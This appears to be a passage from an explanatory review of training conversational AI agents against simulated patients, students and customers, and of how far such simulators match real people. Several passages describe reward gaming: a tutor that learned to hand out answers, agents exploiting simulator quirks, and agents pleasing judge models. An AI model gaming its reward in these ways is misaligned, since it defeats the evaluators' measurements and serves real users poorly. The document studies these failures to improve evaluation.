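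Training raised the 8-billion-parameter agent's diagnostic accuracy on one benchmark from 49% to 60%, and its empathy score from 43.2 to 93.8. Without the reward for each message, accuracy reached only 52%. In a separate comparison, five people without medical training read conversations, without taking part in them, and preferred the agent's to those of four other models. Two doctors also rated the agent's clinical skills.

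ResidencyRL scores the whole consultation at the end, including the notes and treatment plan that the agent files. Separate judge calls cover different parts, which add up to at most 3 points:

| What the judge scores | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Treatment plan, urgency and follow-up | 1.00 |
| Diagnosis | 0.67 |
| Completeness of the medical history | 0.33 |
| Communication | 0.33 |
| Written notes | 0.33 |
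| Conversational style | 0.33 |

The program then deducts 2 points if the agent invented clinical information and 3 if it recommended something dangerous for that patient, which is enough to cancel the score of an otherwise perfect consultation.

Only 2% of the training mixture consists of deliberately difficult patients, who might, for example, play down the symptoms of a heart attack. With these patients, the agent also loses 3 points for missing a warning sign or underestimating the urgency, and 2 points for failing to ask a critical question. With other patients, a missed question mainly lowers the score for completeness.

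### The penalty after 30 turns

A doctor who asks about every possible symptom will miss little, but few patients would put up with it. Liévin and colleagues found that their agent did this unless they limited the length. They therefore deduct

p(n) = 0.1 + 0.09 × ( n − 30 ), for n from 30 to 40

where n is the number of turns. There is no deduction below 30 turns, and above 40 it stays at 1.0.

At 33 turns the length penalty is 0.37 points, more than the agent can earn for a complete medical history, and at 40 turns it equals the most the agent can earn for the whole treatment plan. Most consultations stayed well below the limit, although the median grew from about 18 turns to 23 over 100 training steps. The penalty mainly affects consultations with patients who take a long time to open up, some of whom may have the most to hide.

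Penalizing each turn could also encourage an agent to put several questions in one message. Oncologists who reviewed 100 ResidencyRL cases said this was a recurring fault and warned that it could overwhelm patients. The study didn't test whether the turn penalty caused it, and the simulator discourages it by answering only one question at a time.

Feng and colleagues instead limited length by giving each training conversation a random budget of 2 to 10 turns and telling the agent how many remained. At the budget it was trained on, an agent trained with a fixed budget did almost as well as one trained with random budgets, but it kept to the same length when given a different budget. Random budgets are useful if a clinic may later want shorter or longer interviews.

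### What ResidencyRL improved

Liévin and colleagues compared the trained agent with the original model on 200 ordinary and 200 difficult simulated patients. The trained agent improved most at taking a history. For social and lifestyle questions, its average score rose from 1.31 to 2.64 out of 5 with ordinary patients. The share of good diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%.

The table shows how often each model made a safety error with difficult patients.

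| Error | Original model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a warning sign | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Recommended something dangerous | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | 4.0% | 4.5% |

These tests used the same scoring system as the training, so they mostly show that the agent learned to earn the reward. Liévin and colleagues also found that their automatic grader is biased in favour of the trained agent. On two sets of cases from AgentClinic, an outside benchmark, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81.4% to 85.6% on one and from 53.5% to 60.0% on the other, but chance could explain either gain.

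Doctors also compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred the trained agent in 87.6% of cases overall and in 90.7% for gathering information. They preferred it for the safety of the treatment plan in 42.3% and saw no difference in 54.6%. This is strong evidence that doctors approve of how the agent works, but the patients were simulated, so the comparison can't show whether the agent would get the same information from a person.

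### Psychiatrists playing the patients

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. A psychiatric intake interview depends heavily on trust, because the patient may conceal the most important facts and often no laboratory test can reveal them.

The patient simulator calls Gemini 3 Flash twice per turn, once to update the patient's mood and reliability and once to write the reply. The patient can be anxious or frustrated, for example, and may tell the truth, withhold facts, exaggerate or forget. A patient who doesn't feel understood may deny something they would have admitted if they did.

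The simulated user's starting mood and reliability are random, so the agent can't rely on one approach. But if moods differed within a GRPO group, each rollout's advantage would depend partly on which mood it happened to get.

Schmidgall and colleagues trained the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. About half of its training cases were psychiatric, drawn from a pool of 48,243, and most of the rest were general medical cases. No clinician individually reviewed the diagnoses and treatments in the psychiatric training cases. Diagnosis and treatment make up about half of the clinical score, so the agent cannot earn a high reward through empathy alone. The deductions resemble those in ResidencyRL, and the turn penalty is the same.

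In the main test, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, the same psychiatrist talked to both the trained agent and the original model, in random order and at least two days apart. Fifteen other psychiatrists graded the transcripts, and neither group knew which model was which.

| Measure | Original model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills, out of 5 | 2.32 | 3.04 |
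| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Complete and appropriate treatment | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Good communication practices followed | 65.2% | 82.0% |

The trained agent had the higher overall score in 46 of the 60 scenarios, but its skills were only just above "satisfactory" and more than half of its treatment plans were inadequate. In a separate test with 256 deliberately difficult simulated patients, it underestimated the urgency in 12.9% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the original model. Many of these patients were hiding a crisis behind an ordinary complaint. A filter on the agent's messages can't catch this error, because it results from the agent not asking a question it needed to ask.

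### Simulated patients against psychiatrists

The same 60 scenarios also show how much the simulated patient and the automatic grader changed the result. Effect size here is the average gain from training divided by how much that gain varies between scenarios.

| Who played the patient | Who graded | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Psychiatrist | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrist | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.48 |
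| Simulator | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.11 |

The grader doubled the apparent effect, and the simulated patient enlarged it further. Less variation in the scores may explain part of this, but the average gain also grew, from 0.21 with psychiatrists as patients to 0.34 with the simulator, as graded by Gemini on a scale from 0 to 1.

The simulator also did poorly at showing where the agent had improved. Across scenarios, gains in the fully simulated test correlated at only 0.09 with gains in the human test. A developer could use such a simulator to compare two versions of an agent, but not to find the scenarios where the new version is weak.

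The trained agent took a median of 16 clinician turns per interview with simulated patients and 60 with psychiatrists. The original model took 8 with both. The test with psychiatrists had no turn limit, but a 60-turn interview would have received the full penalty in training, so the agent had evidently not learned to stop before turn 30 in general. It may have learned to stop when it had enough information, which the psychiatrists revealed more slowly. The chat software also differed between the two settings, and Schmidgall and colleagues didn't separate its effect from the patient's.

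Psychiatrists are unusual patients because they know what an interviewer is looking for and may present symptoms in a textbook way. The long interviews could also have helped them guess which model had been trained. The graders' scores are less vulnerable to this problem, and the gain in score did not correlate significantly with the extra length.

Of these four groups, only Feng and colleagues report consultations with real patients. Twenty people, from their twenties to their eighties, discussed their own health problems with DoctorAgent-RL online. The agent named exactly the right condition in 14 of the 20 cases (70%). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. The trial had no comparison with another model or a doctor, so it doesn't show how much the simulated training helped.

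The psychiatric study, by contrast, makes a careful comparison but involves no real patients. Together, the two studies make medicine the best-tested field in this section, but neither shows that patients would be better off.

### Teaching without giving the answer away

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as a mathematics tutor, with Llama 3.1 8B as the student. They chose 10,000 training problems that the student could solve in 1% to 60% of attempts, so that each was difficult but solvable.

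In half the conversations, the student starts with an attempted solution, and in the other half the tutor asks for one. They talk for at most 16 turns. The student then tries the problem several times with the conversation in its context, and the share of correct answers is the solve rate, r_solve.

A tutor could maximise this number by stating the answer. To prevent this, a judge model checks whether the tutor gave away the solution and whether its help was suitable. The reward is

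r = r_solve − λ, if any check fails

r = r_solve, otherwise

Suppose the penalty λ for giving away the answer is 0.5. A tutor that gives away the answer and brings the student's solve rate to 90% gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while one that offers hints and brings it to 60% gets 0.6. Giving away the answer increases the reward only if it raises the solve rate by more than λ, so a λ of 1 should remove the incentive, provided the judge detects that the tutor gave away the answer.

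The table gives results on 500 new problems. The gain is the student's solve rate after the conversation minus the rate before it, in percentage points. The teaching score comes from a separate model that rates how well the tutor guides the student.

| Tutor | Gain | Gave away the answer | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
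| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained, λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give away the answer almost every time. Setting the penalty λ to 0.5 prevented most of this and kept most of the gain. Even with λ at 1, the tutor still gave away 18.4% of answers. The training judge may have missed some cases, training may not have fully removed the behavior, or the different judge used in the test may have been stricter.

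LearnLM, Google's specialised tutoring model, had the best teaching score in the table but the smallest student gain. Either good teaching helps this simulated student very little, or the teaching score measures the wrong things. Only a test with human students could show which explanation is right.

### Can a model that knows the mathematics play a learner?

The best argument for this simulated student is that its errors are real, since it fails at least 40% of its attempts at each problem. A stronger model playing a confused pupil would have to suppress its knowledge, which GPT-4o often failed to do when it played the user.

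But a student that solves a problem in even a few of its attempts already has the method in its weights, so a hint may only make it choose that method more often. A child who has never understood fractions needs an explanation, and may not be able to follow a hint that is enough for Llama. A tutor trained with this student could therefore become good at prompting recall without learning to explain anything new.

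The simulated student also doesn't learn in the ordinary sense. Its weights never change, so if the program deleted the conversation, the solve rate would return to where it started. The test uses the same problem the tutor has just discussed, so the tutor can raise the solve rate by giving away the answer.

A builder could improve the measure by testing the student on a new problem that needs the same method, so that copying the answer no longer helps. The builder could also compare the tutor with one that says only "check your work and try again". If the student improves nearly as much with the simpler tutor, most of the gain comes from having another attempt.

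The two main tests in the tutoring study use a simulated student and an automatic teaching score, so the evidence for tutoring is much weaker than the evidence for medicine. The results show that a penalty can stop a tutor from giving away answers, but not that people learn more from that tutor.

### Clients with concerns they don't mention

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained agents to make sales calls for a food-delivery company, either to persuade restaurants to join a paid promotion or to sign up couriers for a bonus scheme. The client can only accept or refuse, so the tasks are closer to persuasion than to bargaining over terms.

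Each simulated client has three to six hidden concerns, drawn from a list written with the company's specialists. Each concern includes the client's objection, the conditions that would resolve it and the mistakes that would make things worse, such as promising too much. The simulator records the client's willingness to accept, which can rise meaningfully only when the agent makes progress on a concern. The client accepts if willingness is high enough and the agent has dealt with enough concerns. A program can therefore check whether the client has changed its mind, but the agent is learning to satisfy the specialists' theory of why clients accept.

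The agent earns +1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal. Each turn then gets credit based on how the client's willingness changed:

A_turn = A_call × z × m × exp( τz )

Here A_call is the usual GRPO advantage, and m is the size of the change relative to the largest in the group. The value of z is +1 if the change agrees with the call's advantage and −1 if it doesn't, and τ sets how strongly that agreement matters. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a failed call has an advantage of −1. A turn that raised willingness by half the largest amount gets −1 × −1 × 0.5 × 0.61, or about +0.30, so training reinforces that turn even though the call failed.

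The formula seems flawed because turns that leave willingness unchanged keep the full advantage of the call. In a successful call with an advantage of +1, such a turn gets +1, while a turn that helped a little (m = 0.2) gets only 0.33.

The training also uses the client's hidden concerns. It computes the agent's word probabilities with and without the concerns in its context, and trains the version without them to imitate the version with them. With the 4-billion-parameter agent and restaurant clients, this method alone gave an acceptance rate of 38.7%, compared with 32.8% for imitating a 32-billion-parameter model that couldn't see the concerns. Adding the credit for single turns raised the rate from 38.7% to 46.3%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary GRPO.

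The 8-billion-parameter agent's acceptance rate rose from 26.2% to 48.5% with restaurants and from 22.2% to 44.3% with couriers. In a further test, its success also improved with all six simulator models. However, how easily the simulated clients accepted the same offer varied greatly between these models, and the untrained agents persuaded almost none of the clients played by DeepSeek-V3.2. An acceptance rate of 48.5% is therefore weak evidence of how many real restaurants would sign up.

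Three specialists read 500 conversations and found a clear reason for the simulated client's decision in 94.8% of them, compared with 71.4% for an earlier simulator without hidden concerns. The decisions therefore make sense to an expert reader, but real clients might decide differently, and all the acceptance rates come from simulated clients. A company could check this fairly easily by having both versions of the agent call a random sample of restaurants. It should also record how many later regret joining.

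Counselling is harder to measure because the relationship develops over many sessions. In the psychiatric study, the psychiatrists who played patients also completed a questionnaire on the working relationship between therapist and client. They marked all of it as not applicable in 41.7% of conversations, and in the 21 pairs with usable answers the trained agent scored 2.45 and the original model 2.48. These limited results suggest that better interviewing is not evidence of better therapy.

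### Keeping patients and students consistent

All of these simulations fail if the simulated person changes for no reason, for example if a patient denies a symptom reported five minutes earlier. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* trains simulators to avoid this. It measures consistency automatically in three ways, by comparing the simulator's lines with the persona prompt, comparing the lines with each other, and asking questions. It checks each measure against human annotations, then uses the measures as rewards to train a simulated patient, a student and a social chat partner. Training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

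The human annotations support using these measures to detect inconsistency, but they don't show that an agent trained with the more consistent simulators would serve people better.

A simulator can also be too consistent. A frightened patient may deny drinking at first and admit it later, and a student who can't add fractions should be able to after a good lesson. A reward that penalizes every departure from the original description will train a simulated student who never learns. Builders should keep facts such as Wendi's prescription constant, but let knowledge, mood and willingness to talk change when the agent's behavior warrants it.

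## Comparing simulated users with real people

A simulated customer can follow its scenario exactly and still behave unlike real customers. To measure the difference, researchers replace the simulated user with people and keep the agent, tasks and reward the same. Any change in the agent's success rate beyond chance then comes from the change of users.

A comparison of simulated users with real people is valid only if everything else stays the same. In *MIMESIS*, for example, a GPT-5.5 agent did far better with leading commercial models as the user than the 63.6% reported with people. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people and an older agent, GPT-5.2. If both figures come from the same human conversations, part of the gap comes from the better agent.

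### The User-Sim Index

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 US adults to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three people per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. After each conversation, the person or model rated the agent in a survey.

The User-Sim Index combines six measures of how closely a simulator matches real people. The table compares the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with the agreement between separate groups of people.

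| Part | What it covers | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| D2 | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| D3 | Questions, hedging and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| D4 | Emotion, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcomes | The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Eval | Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 |
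| **Index** | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

D1 to D4 each average several statistics, and each statistic gets a score of

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's value and H is the human one. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. The whole index is

USI = ( D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval ) / 6

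ECE, the expected calibration error, is the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over five levels of task difficulty. Eval is 100 minus the average difference in survey answers, as a percentage of the rating scale.

Style accounts for more than 40% of DeepSeek-V3.1's shortfall, but some of the eight style statistics hardly matter for training. One, for example, is how often the user types a dash. In a test on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used dashes in 59% of its messages, while people used them in 1.7% of theirs. Correcting this alone would add about two points to GPT-5-mini's index.

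More capable models are not reliably better simulated users, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 66.0.

The index also misses some serious faults because its behavioural parts compare averages over many conversations. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, for example by giving it the wrong goal or telling it to approve faulty work. The index's behavioural score detected none of these faults, while three other sets of measures each detected five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they also designed the test. The tasks involved making things such as web apps, so the results may differ for customer service.

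### Complete answers and little frustration

Simulated customers write fuller messages to the agent than real people do. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent failed to find the account. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in a full sentence that labelled each detail, and the agent found the order immediately. The simulated conversation took three turns, while the human one took eight.

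Simulated users also react more gently when the agent makes a mistake. When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the user, apologised and suggested another way to proceed. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These figures include messages that didn't follow a mistake, so they don't directly measure how users respond to errors.

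The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. With most general-purpose models as the user, it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time. Prompting didn't easily fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it also hedged twice as often as people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

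Newer simulators may push back too often rather than too rarely. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, had models write the user's next message in real chatbot conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user said. The real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, did so after 27.1% of both, and four of the five simulators pushed back more than the real users did.

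Luna objected more often when the assistant was wrong. After a challenge, it pushed back 49% of the time if a judge model considered the assistant incorrect and 21% of the time if not. People pushed back 24% and 19% of the time, respectively. An agent trained with a simulator like Luna would get plenty of practice with factual corrections, but less with customers who are mistaken and insist anyway. Models supplied all of Huang's labels, and general chat differs from customer service, so builders should measure pushback for each simulator.

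### Success as the database and the customer see it

The human study also compared τ-bench's reward with participants' judgments. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. They judged 33% of the conversations with full reward to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were nearly the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

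The participants were sometimes wrong because they couldn't check the shop's database, but the result still shows that a rising reward is poor evidence of happier customers. A correct refusal also earns the same reward as a completed request. When participants said a policy had prevented success, the conversation got full reward 81% of the time.

A simulated user's opinion of an agent can't easily replace a real person's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% of the scale for overall score.

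### Whom simulated users represent worst

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated users represent some people better than others. They recruited about 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The US participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in three age groups. Participants in the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34.

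Each participant was assigned four of 18 τ-bench retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. One of the 18 was Yusuf Rossi's exchange, but participants played "User b63" because the researchers had removed names and personality traits.

Before testing with people, they varied only the simulator on all 115 retail tasks. The same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that changed its simulator between two tests could easily attribute a gain of about nine points to the agent when it came from the simulator.

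On the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with GPT-4o as the user. The results with people were:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

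Simulated users matched AAVE speakers least well. Among people aged 18 to 34, they matched Indian participants equally badly, with a calibration error of 18.9 for both groups. The difference in success between the two American groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. But race and dialect always went together in the study, so it can't show which of them mattered. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

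The calibration errors are probably overstated. The researchers sorted tasks by their results in five simulated runs, then compared people with those same runs. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks in the "0%" group probably had a true success rate above zero. But the researchers compared every group of people with the same simulated results, so this can't easily explain the differences between those groups.

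No single prompt suited every group. Telling the simulator to use fewer polite phrases reduced the error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

### Paid participants and real customers

All these participants were acting out a script, which can make people look harder to serve than real customers are. Participants can misread the description of what they are supposed to want, a mistake real customers don't make, although they too give unclear answers. In a sample of 45 failed conversations with people, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures, compared with 40.0% when the user was simulated.

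Other study design choices may make participants seem easier for agents to work with. Zhou and colleagues used a model to screen their conversations and kept only those in which the participant had followed the instructions well. Their chat window also showed participants some of the agent's tool calls, which few shops would show their customers. People aren't always harder partners than simulated users, as the students in UserRL's guessing games showed.

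Participants told to buy something also have no reason to lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator part of a real conversation and compared its next message with the customer's. A model rated both messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

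Simulated customers were too keen by an average of 0.40 levels when the real customer never bought, and by 0.09 when they did. With a prompt that allowed the simulator to lose interest, they were too keen by 0.10 for non-buyers and too reluctant by 0.19 for buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator still doesn't distinguish the customers who should walk away. But even a perfect simulator would show errors in these directions, because no simulator can predict with certainty who will eventually buy.

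There is stronger evidence that the ordinary prompt makes simulated customers too keen overall. After a sales pitch, 75.2% of simulated replies showed the customer considering the offer, compared with 45.3% of real ones. An agent trained with such customers would probably learn to pitch too often.

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) let participants choose a maths problem to solve or a document to write, which gave them a more personal stake. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine AI assistants, then tested whether simulated users led to similar ratings of the assistants. Without a user profile, the correlation with human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for writing. Adding profiles of each person's habits and preferences raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. However, a model wrote those profiles from the same human conversations, and someone building a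 simulator wouldn't have that information about new users.

### Realistic style and realistic difficulty

A simulator can match people on one measure but not on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the simulated user, had a calibration error of 0.081, the same as between groups of people, but its style score was only 26.4 and its index 60.3. GPT-5.1 came close to people on D4, with a score of 88.1, but its calibration error was 0.172, about twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

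Different tests of realism can also give conflicting results for the same model. GPT-4o-mini ranks sixth of the 31 simulators on the User-Sim Index. But in *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), both human judges and a trained classifier rated conversations from a prompted GPT-4o-mini very low for realism, while a fine-tuned model with only half a billion parameters did well.

The four fine-tuned simulators in the index scored between 46.9 and 67.2, with UserLM-8B at 62.0. Yet Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants than prompted ones. Several differences between the index and training could explain this:

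- **Wording counts for more in the index.** A simulated Yusuf who writes oddly but keeps his fallback to himself can teach the agent more than a natural-sounding one who volunteers it.
- **Survey answers may not matter.** They make up a sixth of the index, but training with a state check never uses them.
- **The tasks are different.** τ-bench scripts are long and strict, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the agent's low success with fine-tuned simulators to trouble following them. An assistant that helps people write may not need a user who can follow such a script.

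A low score can still reveal a real problem, such as a simulator that keeps losing track of its goal. A shop shouldn't train its agent with that simulator, however human it sounds. A fine-tuned simulator can still score high. The 9-billion-parameter *MIMESIS* simulator beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 on this index and also trained better agents than GPT-5.5 did.

### A small comparison before training

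A builder can find a large difference in difficulty with far fewer conversations than these studies used. If n people each have one conversation and the agent's true success rate is p, the smallest gap that the test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

This uses the usual 5% significance level and assumes the builder has run the simulator often enough to know its success rate precisely. The table sets p at 64%. The costs are based on the $5.33 to $6.50 that Dou and colleagues paid per conversation.

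| Conversations with people | Margin of error | Smallest detectable gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points | 19 points | $270–330 |
| 100 | ±9 points | 13 points | $530–650 |
| 200 | ±7 points | 10 points | $1,070–1,300 |
| 800 | ±3 points | 5 points | $4,300–5,200 |

One hundred conversations is a sensible minimum and should be enough to detect a gap like the 14 points between people and the easiest simulator in Zhou and colleagues' study. Comparing groups of customers takes more. Detecting the 11-point difference between the two American dialect groups would take about 310 conversations per group.

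The comparison could run as follows:

1. **Choose 50 tasks.** Cover every domain and level of difficulty. Sort the tasks using earlier simulated runs, so that lucky results don't count twice.
2. **Recruit 100 people, two per task.** Use actual customers if possible. Before the chat, ask them to explain the goal and any fallback in their own words, which should catch most misreadings.
3. **Run the simulator eight times per task.** Keep the agent, tools, rules and turn cap the same. With 400 simulated conversations, the detectable gap rises from 13 to about 15 points.
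4. **Compare more than success.** Record when users reveal each part of the goal, how many messages they send and how often they leave early. Ask people whether they got what they wanted, and read the conversations where their answer disagrees with the state check.
5. **Decide in advance what gap is too large.** If the simulator is more than 15 points easier or harder than people, change its prompt or model and run it again. The same human conversations can guide these changes, but the final check needs new people, because repeated adjustments can fit the simulator to the first 100.

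## What the agent learns from a simulated counterpart

Suppose an agent's success rate with a simulated Yusuf Rossi rises from 50% to 78% during training. The reward alone can't show why.

The agent may have become better at the task. It checks the stock, tells the customer that his preferred keyboard is unavailable and asks what he would accept instead, which should work with almost any customer.

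An agent trained with a simulated customer may adapt to a narrow kind of customer. If the simulated customer always gives his name, postcode and order number in one complete sentence, the agent can come to depend on that. It will then serve customers who write the same way well, but struggle with one who types only a surname and postcode, such as "rossi 19122".

The agent may instead have learned to exploit the simulator, gaining reward through quirks that people don't share. For example, it might ask "What do your instructions say about alternatives?" because the question makes the simulator recite its fallback, though no real customer could answer it. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulators often agree with an agent's mistakes, so an agent can learn to get their agreement instead of completing the task.

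Testing the agent with a simulated user it did not train with helps identify real skill, because gains that depend on the training user should shrink. Narrow adaptation and exploitation can produce the same pattern of scores, so someone also has to read the conversations and judge whether any real customer would respond as the simulated user did.

### Changing only the simulator

The most direct evidence comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. Suh and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant with GRPO, changing the simulated user and nothing else. The four main simulators all came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

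- Role-play 1 receives a prompt with the user's general intent and writes every message.
- Role-play 2 opens with a real person's first message from WildChat and writes the rest.
- Role-play 3 does the same but also gets a persona, such as an impatient user.
- The fine-tuned simulator also opens with a real message, but has trained on the user's side of 268,636 WildChat conversations.

Conversations had at most five user messages. Two judge models, which were given the user's intent, scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the average score was the reward. One run took about 100,000 conversations and three days on eight GPUs.

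The first test used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations that WildChat's developers had held back. The assistant wrote the next reply in each, and three new judge models checked it against a list of about 11 requirements. The win rate is the share of conversations in which the trained assistant met more requirements than the untrained one, with ties counting as half.

| Training user | Win rate over untrained assistant | Requirements met |
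|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Role-play 1 | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-play 2 | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play 3 | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The ranking was the same with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over role-play 1 was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not statistically significant in mathematics and coding. Training with the fine-tuned simulator seems to have improved how the assistant responds to people more than its ability to solve problems.

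Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, by having the judges score its next reply in real conversations. On WildBench, this assistant tied with the one trained on the fine-tuned simulator and beat all three role-play versions, winning 57% to 63% of comparisons. WildBench favours this method because its format matches the training. Even so, a team that already has real conversations should try this cheaper method before paying for a prompted simulator.

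### What 283 people preferred

For the second test, Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns, chose one each time and explained why.

| Comparison | Win rate for the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play 1, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
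| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against role-play 1 | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training the assistant on 100,000 conversations with the role-playing user brought no improvement that people could detect. Participants often described its replies as thorough but stiff and full of bullet points. They found the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user more personal and attentive to context, though some thought it wrote too much.

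The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning. People tested only role-play 1, the weakest of the three prompted simulators, and it lacked the real opening messages that the fine-tuned simulator had. On WildBench, adding real openings to role-play accounted for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the two simulators. People might therefore have seen a smaller difference with role-play 2 or 3.

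The side-by-side design also limits what the study can show about long conversations. After each choice, both assistants continued from the preferred reply, so mistakes in the rejected reply did not carry over into later turns.

The larger limitation for a shop is that the assistants were small and were trained in open-ended chat, with judge models supplying the reward. Suh and colleagues expect their fine-tuned simulator to struggle with the long instructions in τ-bench, so nobody knows whether it would also train a better customer-service agent.

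### Swapping the simulated users

Suh and colleagues then paired every assistant with every simulator. They added a fifth simulated user, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, that no assistant had trained with. The table gives average judge scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test user | Untrained | Trained with role-play 1 | Trained with role-play 2 | Trained with role-play 3 | Trained with fine-tuned |
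|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play 1 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-play 2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-play 3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned, unseen | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with role-play 1 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator look equally good when role-play 1 plays the user, but their scores differ by nearly ten points with the unseen user. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have missed this difference.

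The table also shows why a test with another simulator can't replace a test with people. Training with role-play 1 raised the score by 20.0 points with that simulated user and by 11.9 with the unseen one, so more than half the gain seemed to transfer. Yet people preferred this assistant no more often than the untrained one. The scores in the table appear to come from the same judges that supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce what those judges score highly.

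When the fine-tuned simulator was the test user, the assistant trained with role-play 2 fell further behind as conversations got longer, but the gap stayed about the same when role-play 2 was the test user. Suh and colleagues suggest that each unfamiliar message takes the conversation further from what the assistant has practised. But the comparison groups conversations by length, and the longer ones may also have involved harder requests.

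### When a larger simulator helps

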